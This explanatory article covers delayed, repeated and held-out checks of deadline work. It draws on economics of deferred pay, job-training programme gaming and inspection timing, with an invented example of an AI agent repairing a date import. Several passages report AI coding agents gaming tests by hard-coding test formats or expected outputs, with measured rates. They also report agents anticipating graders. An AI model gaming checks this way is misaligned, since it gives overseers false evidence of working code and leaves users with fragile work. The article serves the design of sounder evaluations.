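# Delayed, repeated and held-out evaluation of work done to a deadline

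## What a check at the deadline misses, and three ways to check again

Delayed, repeated and held-out evaluation are ways of judging work beyond a single inspection on the day it is due. Usually that inspection, the deadline check, is the only one. For example, a client runs acceptance tests on a contractor's software and pays the invoice, or a program that trains an AI model runs some tests on the model's code and records a score. Any work that passes earns full marks, but some of it is fragile, meaning that it fails later or on cases the check did not cover. Durable work keeps doing what the client wanted after the deadline, on the cases that matter.

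Delayed evaluation postpones the grading, or the last part of it, until some time after the work is submitted. Repeated evaluation checks the same work more than once over time. Held-out tests, also called hidden tests, grade the work on cases that the worker cannot read or run while working, whereas visible tests are open to the worker. AI agents, meaning AI models that carry out long tasks through many actions of their own, have made it a practical question whether any of these methods removes the incentive to produce fragile work, and what drawbacks each has. *SpecBench* (2026), a set of 30 programming tasks, points out that such agents produce more code than any developer can review, which leaves automated tests as the main form of oversight.

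### A repair due on Friday

A shop buys from several suppliers, each of which posts a file of deliveries every night. A small program, the import, copies each file into the shop's database. The import has stopped working, and the shop gives an AI agent until Friday to repair it so that every delivery is recorded with the right date. The first line of each file gives the supplier's date format. The visible tests fetch the newest file from the largest supplier, run the import on it, and compare the dates in the database with the supplier's records.

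The agent opens the test files, sees that every date has the day first (04/03/2026 for 4 March), and hard-codes that format into the program as a fixed value. The program should have worked out the format from the first line of the file. The tests pass on Friday, as they would have with a durable repair.

All of this is plausible. Tiwari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *It's About Time*, studied 151 date and time bugs in open-source Python projects and found that most involved building a date or time value incorrectly, often because the programmer had misunderstood how a library behaves. People make such mistakes even when they have no test to game, and agents also game tests they can read. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) describes an agent that opens the file of test cases, finds the exact expected outputs, and writes code that returns them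 instead of computing them. The study counts writing that code as misconduct, but not reading the test files.

The hard-coded repair has two faults. First, it is narrow, because it fails on cases that no test covered. One small supplier writes the month first, so its 03/04/2026 means 4 March, but the import records 3 April without any error message. A date such as 03/25/2026 would stop the program, because there is no month 25. Anyone who tried the small supplier's file on Friday would see this fault.

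The repair also decays, meaning that it stops working when time passes or conditions change. Three weeks after the deadline, the largest supplier starts to write dates with the year first, and says so in the first line of its file. The import ignores that line and fails. A Friday test could have caught this only if somebody had guessed that the format might change and had made up a file to match, in which case the fault would have been found on Friday and classed as narrowness. Decay covers the failures that a test at the deadline misses because they depend on a later change that the tester did not think to imitate.

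Programs that move data on a schedule often decay in this way. Tu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Auto-Validate by-History*, collect cases from large companies. At Google, a program that had recorded the age of web documents in days began to record it in hours, so a 30-day-old document was given an age of 720. At Amazon, a column of language codes changed from "en-gb" to "en-GB" and ended up holding both. Such failures tend to go unnoticed, and they can do real damage. When Google fixed one data fault behind a recommendation model in its app store, the rate of app installations rose by 2%. Eshun, Murage and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines*, add renamed columns, moved files, revoked credentials and expiring certificates to the list of causes. Some of these would break even a durable repair, which is one reason why a later failure alone does not prove that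 the worker did a poor job.

### Which check finds which fault

| Check | Narrowness (the small supplier's dates) | Decay (the large supplier's switch) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tests, Friday only | missed | missed |
| Hidden test on the small supplier's file, Friday only | found | missed |
| The same visible tests, rerun a month later | missed | found |
| The same visible tests, rerun every month | missed | found, with a new chance each month |
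| Hidden tests on a fresh file from a random supplier, every month | a new chance each month | a new chance each month |

The rerun finds the switch only because the visible tests fetch a new file each time. Tests that used stored copies of Friday's files would pass again a month later, unless something the program depends on, such as a library, had changed. A later check has to use whatever may have changed in the meantime.

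Repeating a check can catch changes that happen after a single recheck. If a switch happens in week six, a recheck in week four misses it, but a monthly series catches it in week eight. Repetition only helps find faults that the check can detect, though. Twelve monthly runs on the large supplier's file give no information about the small supplier's file. The hidden cases must also differ from the visible ones in the right way. In *SpecBench*, the visible tests exercise features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them as a real user would.

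In software, the conditions also change because people keep editing the program. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, reconstructed 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. They gave agents each later task twice, once on top of the human developers' earlier changes and once on top of the agent's own, with the same hidden tests both times. The agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when working on their own code. The gap was 14.0 points when the tests for all earlier tasks also had to pass. Two-thirds of the agent-built starting points already failed some earlier test, and only 1.9% of the tasks that began from those ended with every test passing.

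In one of their cases, an agent's first change split text into lines incorrectly and failed hidden tests. The agent reused the faulty logic in the next task and failed again, though it solved that task when it started from the developers' code. A hidden test at the deadline would have caught the fault before it spread. Someone who saw only the second failure could easily have mistaken it for decay.

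Agents may also leave code that passes every test but is hard to build on. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) describes a patch that deleted an interface the specification required. The tests passed because a fallback elsewhere caught the error, but the next developer would find the interface missing. Pan and colleagues looked for this problem and did not find it. When the inherited code passed all earlier tests and the next task still needed solving, agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers' (2.7 points better, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 worse to 6.1 better). This is better evidence than a few chosen cases, but it covers only three tasks in a row, built on human patches with a median of 17 changed lines, and structural damage may well take longer to show.

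### How a score becomes behaviour

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and shifts towards whatever scored well. An episode is one attempt, from the first action until the agent stops acting. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, scores the work, and the reward is the number that training raises. After a batch of episodes, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine what it does. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, a teaching page on a basic version of the method, describes the core idea as raising the probability of actions that led to a higher return (the episode's total reward) and lowering the probability of those that led to a lower one.

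Some invented numbers show how this plays out for the import. Suppose that the model hard-codes the format in 30 of every 100 attempts and reads the first line of the file in the other 70. Hard-coding is easy and passes Friday's tests 95% of the time. The careful repair leaves more room for mistakes and passes 60% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average over all attempts is

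0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.705.

Hard-coded repairs score 0.245 above that average and careful ones score 0.105 below it. Common versions of the method compare each result with the average, so each update makes hard-coding more likely and the next batch contains more of it. If both kinds of repair passed Friday's tests equally often, training would favour neither.

Now suppose the grader adds a hidden file from the small supplier, and every careful repair that passes the visible tests also handles this file. Hard-coded repairs then score 0, and the average falls to 0.42. The careful repair scores 0.18 above that average, so the same procedure now favors it over hard-coding.

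Scoring well on the grader's measure without doing what the designer meant to measure is called reward hacking, but it is not always clear what counts. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents programming problems and access to the test file, and counted hard-coded answers as reward hacking. They classed heuristic solutions separately, such as code that solves small inputs by brute force and returns a fixed answer for large ones, because an agent that cannot find the general solution may offer this as its best effort. On 145 problems with sound tests, Anthropic's Claude Code, running a model from 2025, hard-coded answers in 2.1% of cases and submitted heuristics in 20.7%. OpenAI's Codex did each in 0.7%. The distinction matters little to the shop, which gets wrong dates either way, but it matters to the designer of a check, because most of the narrow work may come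 from agents that were not cheating.

### What "incentive" means for a model and for a contractor

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) say that a learner has an incentive to behave in some way when doing so can raise its performance. In machine learning, the word "incentive" need not imply a wish. They distinguish three conditions. The incentive is *present* if the behaviour would raise the reward. It is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance. It is *pursued* if the learner actually does it.

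If the shop inspects the import after a month but the result never reaches the reward, training does not reward durability, however strict the inspection. Even when a result does depend on earlier behaviour, the model may not learn to respond to that incentive if the training method never connects the two. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends articles and is scored on how well it predicts clicks. It could raise its later scores by driving away users who are hard to predict, but a method that looks only at immediate results will not learn to do this. In simple test problems with the same structure, such methods mostly behaved as intended. When the researchers added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst fifth of the learners with copies from the best fifth, the learners began to exploit the long-run effect in many runs. By the same logic, a developer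 selects for durability by keeping whichever version of a model wrote the repairs that still work a month later, even if every update used only Friday's scores.

None of this requires the model to deliberate. The essay *Models Don't Get Reward* compares training to breeding dogs that sit on command rather than giving them biscuits, because reward selects parameters and the model never receives it. *Reward is not the optimization target* goes further and makes the contested prediction that trained agents will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* discusses this prediction alongside rival views, on which advanced systems end up pursuing reward itself or some nearly arbitrary long-term goal, and observes that each of these motivations would produce behaviour that training favours. A perfect record on Fridays could come from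 a model that pursues the score or from one that merely has a habit of copying the format of whatever examples are at hand. The two may behave differently when the shop announces a new check, because the first can adapt at once, while the habit lasts until further training removes it.

A human contractor or firm deciding whether to spend two extra days on a careful repair weighs that time against the money that depends on a later check, the chance that the check finds anything, and perhaps the value of a good name. A single credible announcement of a check can therefore decide how the contractor works before any check takes place. Models are trained over many scored episodes, and effort affects that training only if the grader deducts something for time or the harder method fails more often, as in the numbers above. Evidence about paid people therefore applies only partly to models, because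 it shows how people who foresee a check respond to it, and a model may not foresee one.

The remedies make reward sparser and noisier, because a check that takes a month returns fewer scores than one that takes a minute, and accidents such as a revoked password affect those scores. They also make it harder to work out which of many earlier actions caused a later result (credit assignment). This is already hard, and *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, finds that a single pass or fail gives less information as tasks grow longer. Agents may also learn to predict the checks. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) already lists cases of coding agents keeping or changing code because of what they expect the grader to do.

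## When a later check makes fragile work unprofitable, and how long to wait

Suppose a human contractor, rather than an AI agent, takes on the shop's repair. A short calculation shows when a check some weeks later makes the careful repair worth the extra effort.

### The payoff condition

Let s be the value of the effort that fragile work saves, and let R be the reward that the shop pays only if the work passes the later check. Assume that both kinds of repair pass on Friday. If durable work passes the later check with probability p and fragile work with probability q, a careful contractor expects R × p and spends s more than one who hard-codes, who expects R × q. Care pays when

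R × p − s > R × q.

Moving the terms around gives R × (p − q) > s. The part in brackets is the pass-rate difference, D, which is the chance that durable work passes the later check minus the chance that fragile work does. So durable work pays when

R × D > s.

Suppose the reward R is 100, extra care costs s = 20, and durable work passes 90% of the time while fragile work passes 50%. The difference in pass rates, D, is then 0.4. Extra care raises the expected reward by 40 and costs 20, so the contractor does the careful repair. With the same R and s, the two choices break even at D = 0.2.

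A harder check that lowers both pass rates by the same amount leaves D unchanged. If durable work passed half the time and fragile work one time in ten, D would still be 0.4 and care would still add 40 to the contractor's expected pay, but that pay would be lower overall and the shop might struggle to find anyone for the job. Waiting raises D only when something happens in the meantime that breaks fragile work more often than durable work, such as the largest supplier's change of format. A hidden test on the small supplier's file might give the same D on Friday, without a wait.

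Accidents that break both kinds of work reduce D. If a revoked password or similar mishap ruins a quarter of all repairs before the check, and the shop doesn't look into why they failed, the pass rates fall to 67.5% and 37.5%, so D falls to 0.3 and the gain from care to 30. Paying too early also weakens the incentive for care. If D is 0.4 and the shop pays 60 on Friday and holds back 40, only the 40 depends on the check, so care brings in just 16 more and hard-coding is again more profitable. The shop has to hold back more than 50 to make care more profitable. Paying for some jobs without checking them reduces the gain in the same way.

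A positive D is not always enough for a model in training either. For such a model, s may be zero, and the advantage of hard-coding is then its better pass rate on Friday (95% against 60% in the earlier example). Suppose the trainer rewards only work that passes both on Friday and later, and that the two results are independent for each kind of repair. If careful repairs pass the later check 90% of the time and hard-coded ones 50%, careful repairs earn the reward in 0.60 × 0.90 = 54% of attempts and hard-coded ones in 0.95 × 0.50 = 47.5%, so training favours careful repairs. If hard-coded repairs passed the later check 60% of the time, they would earn the reward in 57% of attempts and training would favour them, even though D would still be positive, at 0.3.

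### What waiting does to a contractor, and not to a model

Suppose a contractor values pay 10% less for each week of waiting, so that 100 due in a week is worth 90 now, and 100 due in two weeks is worth 81. The effort comes at the start, so s stays at 20. Suppose also that D is 0.4 four weeks after the deadline, rises to 0.65 by week ten, and then stays there because most of the changes that could expose the fault have already happened.

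| Week of the check | D | Gain from care when the pay arrives | The same gain, valued at the start | Better choice if hard-coding saves 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 40 | 26 | durable |
| 10 | 0.65 | 65 | 23 | durable |
| 20 | 0.65 | 65 | 8 | fragile |

The week-ten check distinguishes the two kinds of work better than the week-four check but gives the contractor a weaker incentive. The contractor values next week's money at nine-tenths of this week's, so waiting another week strengthens the incentive only if D grows by more than a ninth during that week. Between weeks four and ten D grows by 63%, but it would have to grow by 88% to keep the incentive as strong. If the check comes in week 12 or later, the gain is below 20 and the contractor goes back to hard-coding.

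The shop could make up for the delay with a larger reward. To make care worthwhile, it needs to offer about 76 if the check comes in week four, 88 if it comes in week ten, and 253 if it comes in week twenty.

Ten per cent a week is a steep rate, chosen to make the effect visible. Someone who discounts by 10% a year would still value the week-twenty gain at about 62. But a small firm with wages to pay, or a contractor who doubts that the shop will pay the bill after five months, may discount at a rate closer to 10% a week.

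A longer wait need not weaken the incentive for a model in training. The trainer can store the record of the repair, wait ten weeks for the check, and then attach the result to the old episode as its reward. A reward of 1 counts as 1 whether it arrives after a minute or ten weeks, so the gain stays at 65. Many training methods discount reward by the number of steps in an episode, not by calendar time, so the delay would reduce the reward only if the trainer kept the episode open and counted the wait as extra steps. The drawback for the trainer is having to train on late results about a model that has since changed.

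### The theory of deferred pay

*Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) works out the general problem of when to pay someone, such as a loan officer or a chief executive, whose choices show their consequences only gradually. An earlier version (Inderst and Opp, 2019, Centre for Economic Policy Research) sets out the model in detail. In the model, a worker chooses high or low effort once, at the start. The employer cannot see the choice, but evidence about it arrives over time through output, loan defaults or annual reviews. The employer can commit in advance to any schedule of payments that depends on the evidence so far, but cannot fine the worker. The worker is more impatient than the employer.

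The employer looks for the cheapest payment schedule that gets the worker to accept the job and choose high effort. The worker will choose high effort only if it raises their expected pay, discounted for the wait, by at least enough to make up for the extra effort. This is the condition R × D > s adjusted for impatience, except that the employer can now choose the payment dates and amounts.

The theory measures evidence by a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a record is after high effort with how probable it is after low effort. In the import example, a pass in week four is 1.8 times as probable for durable work as for fragile work (90% against 50%). By week ten the ratio is 3.6 (90% against 25%). The whole record up to a given date never becomes less informative as it grows, although a single late signal may be noisier than an early one, as stock prices often are. If neither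 side minds risk, the cheapest plan pays only for the record that points most strongly to high effort. The choice of date then depends on how fast the strongest possible evidence improves and how fast delay reduces the value of the pay to an impatient worker.

With risk-neutral parties, the payments fall on at most two dates. If the worker has poor alternatives, the employer puts all the pay on the one date when the evidence, discounted for impatience, is worth most. For the shop, that is week four, the date in the table that requires the smallest reward. If the worker has a good offer elsewhere, a second, earlier payment can become useful because it makes the job worth taking, while the later one still gives the worker a reason to be careful. A reward of 76 in week four, with a 90% chance of earning it, is worth about 45 to the contractor at the start, or 25 after the extra effort. If the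 contractor could clear 60 on another job, the shop would have to add something worth 35. That would cost the shop 35 if it paid on Friday and 53 if it paid in week four.

When workers dislike risk, the employer spreads pay over more dates and outcomes, and the standard a worker has to reach for the same pay rises with time. The theory also predicts later pay where the temptation to shirk is stronger, and earlier pay where workers have better outside offers. Inderst and Opp point out that firms with more growth opportunities and more research spending pay their executives later. This fits the theory if early results in such firms reveal little, but other explanations could fit too.

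One of their examples shows the risk of checking too soon. A worker can choose a short-term action, which succeeds half the time in every period, or a long-term action, whose chance of success in period t is 1 − ρ^t, where ρ is between a half and 1. If ρ is 0.9, the long-term action succeeds 10% of the time in period 1, overtakes the short-term action only in period 7, and reaches 88% in period 20. A check in any of the first six periods has a negative D, and paying for success there would reward the action the employer does not want. Something similar could happen with the import if the careful repair had early problems that the hard-coded one avoided.

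### When a regulator sets the delay

After the financial crisis of 2008, several governments made banks delay bonuses so that bad loans and bad advice had time to come to light. A 2010 European directive led to deferrals of up to five years in Austria. In *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2015) use a model to show that a compulsory delay can make bankers less careful.

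In their model, an employee has to bring in deals and screen or manage them with care. The bank sees the deals at once but learns about the care only gradually, as time passes without a default or other bad event. These events also hurt customers or the public, and regulation is justified because the bank does not take all of that harm into account. The regulation forbids the bank to pay any bonus before a minimum date. The bank may change everything else, including how much care it pays for.

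The rule makes employees more careful if the bank had been paying for new deals immediately, regardless of how they turned out. Once the bank has to hold that pay back, it does better to make it depend on the deals' outcomes. Its total wage bill goes up, but each further increase in care adds less to the bill than before, so the bank asks for more care. A very long delay can also increase care, because if the bank asked for less, the employee would be left with too little to make bringing in deals worthwhile.

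The rule backfires if the reward for care was already large enough to make the employee look for deals. In that case the bank had no unconditional bonuses to convert, so the delay only makes care more expensive, and the bank may settle for less of it. In the shop example, a client who has to wait until week twenty must offer 253 instead of the 76 that would have been enough in week four, and may decide that a cheaper, less careful repair is good enough. Hoffmann and colleagues expect this result where the bank bears most of the losses itself, or where one employee finds deals and another screens them. They also warn that higher capital requirements can make compulsory deferral more likely to backfire, because they give banks more reason of their own to be careful.

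These results are theoretical, and they may make waiting look better than it is in practice because they assume that the worker acts at the start and can't influence the evidence afterwards. An American training programme shows what can happen when that assumption is false.

### Training centres that chose the day of the check

The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 funded training for poor and unemployed people in the United States through more than 620 local centres. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) describes the history of the programme's performance measures as one of trial and error. The Department of Labor would set a measure, the centres would learn to game it, and the Department would revise it.

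The programme was meant to produce a lasting rise in trainees' earnings. Judging whether a centre had achieved this requires an estimate of what its trainees would have earned without the training. An experiment that did this at only 16 centres took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million. The Department therefore relied on quicker measures, the most important of which was the share of trainees who were in work on the day they left the programme. Centres that beat their standard received extra budget. Courty and Marschke (2011) report in *The JTPA Incentive System* that the average award in the 1987 programme year was 7% of a centre's budget, and the largest was nearly 60%.

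Training had no natural end, and the centres had some freedom to decide when a trainee had officially left. Under the previous programme, some people had stayed enrolled for two or three years after their last contact, which kept failures out of the figures. The new programme limited this by making centres formally end the enrolment of anyone who had received no training services for 90 days. A centre could still choose the day of its own check within those three months.

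If trainees had a job on the last day of training, the centres on average signed them off that day. If trainees found work during the next 90 days, the centres signed them off as soon as the job began. They did not sign off the others until the 90-day window closed. Courty and Marschke calculate that the employment rate would have been 20% lower on average if centres had had to report it on the day training finished.

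Letting the centre choose the date of the check can greatly reduce D. Suppose, for illustration, that people are in work on 80% of days after good training and 40% after poor training. A check on one fixed day then has a D of 0.4. Now suppose the centre checks on three days, far enough apart to be independent, and reports the best result. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.99 after good training and 1 − 0.6³ = 0.78 after poor training, so D falls to 0.21. Under the 90-day rule, a trainee who drifted in and out of jobs could easily count as a success.

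The centres' behaviour at the end of the financial year is hard to explain if they were keeping people on the books to go on helping them. By then a typical centre had a stock of unemployed trainees it had not yet signed off. Centres comfortably above their standard, or too far below to reach it, tended to sign these trainees off at once, because the failures would not change that year's award or count against the next. Centres in between had reason to wait until the next year to sign them off.

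*An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) reports that manipulating the timing of reports harmed the programme's true goal. The centres that did this most had the smallest earnings gains per trainee, possibly because staff were watching the caseload when they could have been training people. This part of the evidence does not come from random assignment, so weaker centres may also have been more inclined to manipulate dates.

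### The check moves to thirteen weeks

The Department then added a later check. Investigations by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, seemed to show that measuring employment at exit pushed centres towards quick job placement and away from training with lasting effects. The new measures recorded whether people were in work 13 weeks after leaving, their weekly earnings if they were, and how many of the 13 weeks they had worked.

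Accounts of the dates differ a little. Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, report that four 13-week standards were added to the existing ones in the 1988 programme year and that the Department dropped all the exit measures in 1990. Courty and Marschke, in their later account, report that states could at first choose from a list of old and new measures and that the last exit-based outcome measures disappeared only after 1992.

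In early 1994, Courty and Marschke surveyed the 16 centres that had taken part in the experiment, and 11 answered the questions about what happened between exit and follow-up. Staff at nine of the 11 had begun tracking former trainees during those weeks. One centre telephoned them in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13 to see whether they were ready for the follow-up survey, and arranged counselling and job placement for those without work. Another called in week 10 and tried to find jobs by week 13 for anyone unemployed. Some centres paid for childcare, transport or clothes, and some pressed employers to keep people on until the third month. After week 13, they all stopped offering placement and counselling and made no further contact.

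The survey is small, and the managers mostly answered from memory. Some of this help may also have done lasting good, since a person who gets through the first three months of a job may well stay. But Barnow and Smith find it telling that the help appeared when the measure changed and ended on the day the measure did. It looks like check-aimed work, meaning fragile work that the worker strengthens only where the later check will test it. This raises the pass rate of fragile work and so lowers D, however long the wait. Courty and Marschke conclude that the new measures may simply have moved the centres' attention forward by three months, and they suggest measuring on a random date instead.

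Measuring outcomes later also did not stop centres from choosing who counted. Some centres helped people look for work but enrolled them only after they had found a job, so that the centre could record a success and quickly close the case. Barnow and Smith, citing an earlier study, report that at 12 of the 16 experimental centres, 53% of the people who had been offered a place but never formally enrolled had received services anyway. In 1992 the Department required centres to count anyone who received a substantive service.

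The Workforce Investment Act replaced the programme in July 2000 and moved the follow-up to six months (Courty, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011, *U.S. Employment and Training Programs and Performance Standards System Design*). Local offices were still selective about whom they registered. In 2002 the General Accounting Office heard from every state it visited that these offices were leaving many people unregistered, largely because staff worried about their performance figures. In the shop's case, the equivalent would be a contractor who delivers ten repairs and asks for a check on only the best three.

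### How well the measures tracked lasting gains

Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, tested whether the short-run measures predicted long-run benefit. They used the experiment at the 16 centres, which had randomly assigned accepted applicants to the programme or to a control group barred from it for 18 months. They divided the adults into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, race, education and training centre. For each group, they estimated how much the programme had raised earnings and employment over 18 and 30 months, and compared this with the group's average score on each performance measure.

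If the measures worked, groups with higher scores should have gained more. The table shows how much larger the 30-month earnings gain was in groups where the share of trainees in work was ten percentage points higher.

| Trainees | When employment was measured | Difference in 30-month earnings gain | Standard error | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | at exit | −$207 | $393 | 0.7% |
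| Women | 13 weeks later | −$187 | $624 | 0.2% |
| Men | at exit | +$367 | $587 | 1.0% |
| Men | 13 weeks later | +$1,872 | $984 | 8.1% |

For men, the later check looks better, although the result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). For women, neither check is useful. Across all the measures and outcomes, the relationship was often negative, and measuring at 13 weeks instead of at exit usually weakened it. In the closest fit, which was also negative, groups of women with higher hourly wages at exit had smaller employment gains over 18 months, and even this explained only about 12% of the variation. Heckman and colleagues conclude that the short-term measures had essentially zero correlation with the long-term effects.

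The main problem was probably what the measures recorded. Whether someone has a job in week 13 depends heavily on whether they would have had one anyway, and waiting does not change this. Training can also lead people to take further courses, which lowers their earnings at first and raises them later, so a success looks like a failure at 13 weeks. The shop would make the same kind of mistake if it judged the repair by how many deliveries arrived each month, which depends more on the suppliers than on the import.

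This comparison tests whether the measures pick out the kinds of trainee who gain most, not whether the awards made staff work harder. Barnow and Smith give the example of an incentive that raises everyone's gain by $10. That would be a real improvement, but it would leave the relationship between scores and gains across groups unchanged. So the zero correlation is strong evidence against using these measures to decide whom to train, and weaker evidence about effort.

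Barnow and Smith also collect six other studies of the same question, two of which compare different waits. In a programme that trained welfare recipients as home health aides, measures taken three and six months after exit predicted the programme's effects better than measures taken at exit, but six months was hardly better than three. In the invented table above, D likewise stops growing after week ten, and further waiting only costs the contractor money. The measures may have worked so well in the aide programme because all the trainees learned the same occupation. In a study of several welfare-to-work programmes, the longer-term measures did little better than the short-term ones and sometimes did worse.

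The right delay depends on when D rises for the particular kind of work, so no general rule can set it. Heckman and colleagues recommend long-term studies to find out which early measures correlate with lasting results. The shop could do this on a small scale by following a batch of old repairs, some careful and some hard-coded, and noting the week in which their pass rates start to differ.

Even a good study of this kind estimates D as it was before any money depended on the check. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke identify gaming by a fall in the correlation between a measure and the true goal once the measure starts to count, and data from a public-sector organisation fit that pattern. The shop would need to estimate D again after contractors had learned how the shop pays.

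## How often to recheck, and whether to announce it

After deciding how long to wait, the shop has to decide how many times to check. Suppose each check has a 30% chance of finding the fault in a hard-coded import. The chance that three independent checks all miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 66%. If the shop instead runs the same test three times on the same file, and nothing else has changed, the later runs give the same result as the first and the chance stays at 30%.

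Suppose that three of the shop's ten suppliers write dates in a way that the import misreads. A test on a randomly chosen supplier's file has a 0.3 probability of finding the fault, but retesting the same file gives the same result every time. Choosing a supplier at random each month raises the probability to 0.66 after three months, or 0.71 if no supplier is chosen twice. Rechecks therefore have to differ in content or in conditions, though an identical rerun may well catch a fault that appears only some of the time, such as a crash when two files arrive together.

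Each extra check also gives good work another chance to fail by accident. Suppose the shop pays only if the import passes every check, the results of the checks are independent, and durable work passes each one 95% of the time and fragile work 70%.

| Number of checks | Durable work passes all | Fragile work passes all | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 70% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 86% | 34% | 0.51 |
| 6 | 74% | 12% | 0.62 |
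| 12 | 54% | 1% | 0.53 |
| 20 | 36% | 0.1% | 0.36 |

After the sixth check, D starts to fall, because nearly all the fragile work has already failed and further checks mostly catch careful contractors who were unlucky. The shop can do much better by forgiving one failure. If it pays whenever work passes at least 11 of 12 checks, it pays for durable work 88% of the time and fragile work 9% of the time, which gives a D of about 0.80.

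### Checking only some of the work

Checks cost money, so the shop may decide to recheck one job in ten. The gain from care is then a tenth of what it was, and with D at 0.4 the amount at stake has to satisfy

0.1 × 0.4 × amount > 20,

which means more than 500, or five times the reward of 100. With only the 100 at stake, care brings in 4 and costs 20. To make care pay without raising the stake, the shop would have to check more than half of all jobs.

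The 500 has no obvious source. The shop could pay on Friday and demand the money back if the import fails later (a clawback), but this recovers at most the 100 unless the contract adds a penalty, and by then the contractor may have spent the money or closed the business. If the shop withholds payment instead, it doesn't have to recover anything, but it can withhold only 100 on a single job.

With a contractor who does many jobs, the shop can pool the payments. It holds back the pay for ten jobs, 1,000 in total, checks one job at random, and releases all the money if that job passes. Care on any one job then raises the expected payment by 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40, the same as checking every job with 100 at stake. But a contractor who does all ten jobs carefully still loses the whole 1,000 10% of the time, and many small firms would refuse such terms or ask for much more money. A developer can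 give a model the same average incentive through rare, large penalties, though these make the training signal noisier.

Large penalties also give people more reason to hide faults. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* models a firm that can spend money to avoid detection. It concludes that a regulator who makes surprise visits should set the highest fine available, but one who announces visits may do better with a lower fine. This is probably because a firm that knows the date can prepare to hide its faults that day, and a bigger fine makes preparing more worthwhile.

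People may not do this arithmetic. In Uruguay, researchers working with the tax agency randomly assigned about 20,000 small and midsized firms to receive different letters, according to UCLA Anderson Review. One letter had only a standard sentence or two about audits, and another added audit statistics. *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, the resulting study, found that information about audits significantly affected how much tax firms paid, but not in the way the standard economic model predicts, in which taxpayers weigh the chance of an audit against the penalty. The study suggests that the letters frightened people, who then gave little thought to the probability. If so, the shop might get careful work with less than 500 at stake, at least from contractors who have not yet learned how rarely it checks.

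The way the shop picks jobs can also let contractors predict the checks. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog describes audits of India's rural employment scheme in the state of Jharkhand from 2016 to 2019. The state chose whom to audit at random but without replacement, so officials could see who had already been audited. If the shop checks ten contractors this way, one each month, the contractor it visits in January knows it won't be visited again before November, and the last one left knows when its visit will come. Avoiding repeats helped when the shop was choosing suppliers' files to test, because it raised the chance of finding the fault, but it weakens the incentive when contractors can track who has been checked.

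### Announced, unannounced and unpredictable

An announced recheck is in effect a second deadline. A contractor who knows the shop will run the import on 1 June can open the suppliers' files on 31 May, hard-code whatever formats they contain, and pass. The job-training centres did something similar when they phoned former trainees in week 10 to prepare for a check in week 13.

Such patching requires access to the work after the deadline. A model whose training episode has ended cannot patch the import, so an announced date affects it only if it can prepare for that date while still working. An agent that maintains the import for months has that access, as the contractor does.

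Restaurant inspections give some idea of how much a warning changes what inspectors find. Inspectors often visit several restaurants in one building on the same day, so staff at all but the first can probably tell that an inspection is coming. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, compared these days with days when an inspector visited only one restaurant in the building. Inspectors found 7.75% more violations on the lone visits, and 16.3% more of the most serious kind. The warning may have been very short, so these figures probably reflect only faults that staff could fix or hide quickly.

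An unannounced visit can still be easy to predict. Inspectors must visit every American nursing home without warning at least once every 15 months, and about once a year on average. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026) found in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* that 74% of visits came between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. The chance of a visit was close to zero at first and began to climb after about 35 weeks.

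Gandhi and colleagues measured the homes' effort from daily payroll records and patients' clinical assessments. Effort was low just after an inspection and rose as the next one became likely. Patients were more likely to die in the low-effort months, and the mix of patients did not seem to explain this. They estimate, from how effort and mortality varied together, that a rise of one standard deviation in effort lowers mortality by 5.4%.

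They then fitted a model of how homes respond to the risk of a visit and simulated other schedules. In the model, the existing inspections save 886 lives a year compared with having none. Making the timing unpredictable, with the same number of visits, saves 10% more lives, the same gain as from 10% more inspections. Perfectly regular visits save 12.9% fewer. These results depend on homes responding to random visits as the model predicts, because the data come from a system where homes could roughly guess when an inspector would come.

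Random timing helps here because the first increase in the risk of a visit raises effort more than later increases do. Suppose a home makes no extra effort in weeks when a visit is impossible, 2 units when the chance is 4%, and 3 units when it is 8%. If half the weeks carry no risk and half carry 8%, effort averages 1.5 units. If every week carries 4%, the expected number of visits is the same, but effort averages 2 units.

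The shop could get this effect by drawing lots each week, with a one-in-four chance of checking the import. The contractor then faces the same risk next week whether the last check was yesterday or two months ago. Choosing a random day in each calendar month works less well, because a contractor checked on the 3rd is safe until the month ends.

Drawing lots leaves some long gaps between checks. With weekly odds of one in four, there is a 3% chance that any given 12 weeks pass without a check, and a broken import could go unnoticed throughout. Gandhi and colleagues find a similar but small loss for nursing homes, where unpredictable visits would give regulators 2.7% less information about quality in an average week. In their simulations, adding inspections saves 50% more lives when the timing is unpredictable, which suggests that the shop should not treat randomness as a substitute for checking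 often.

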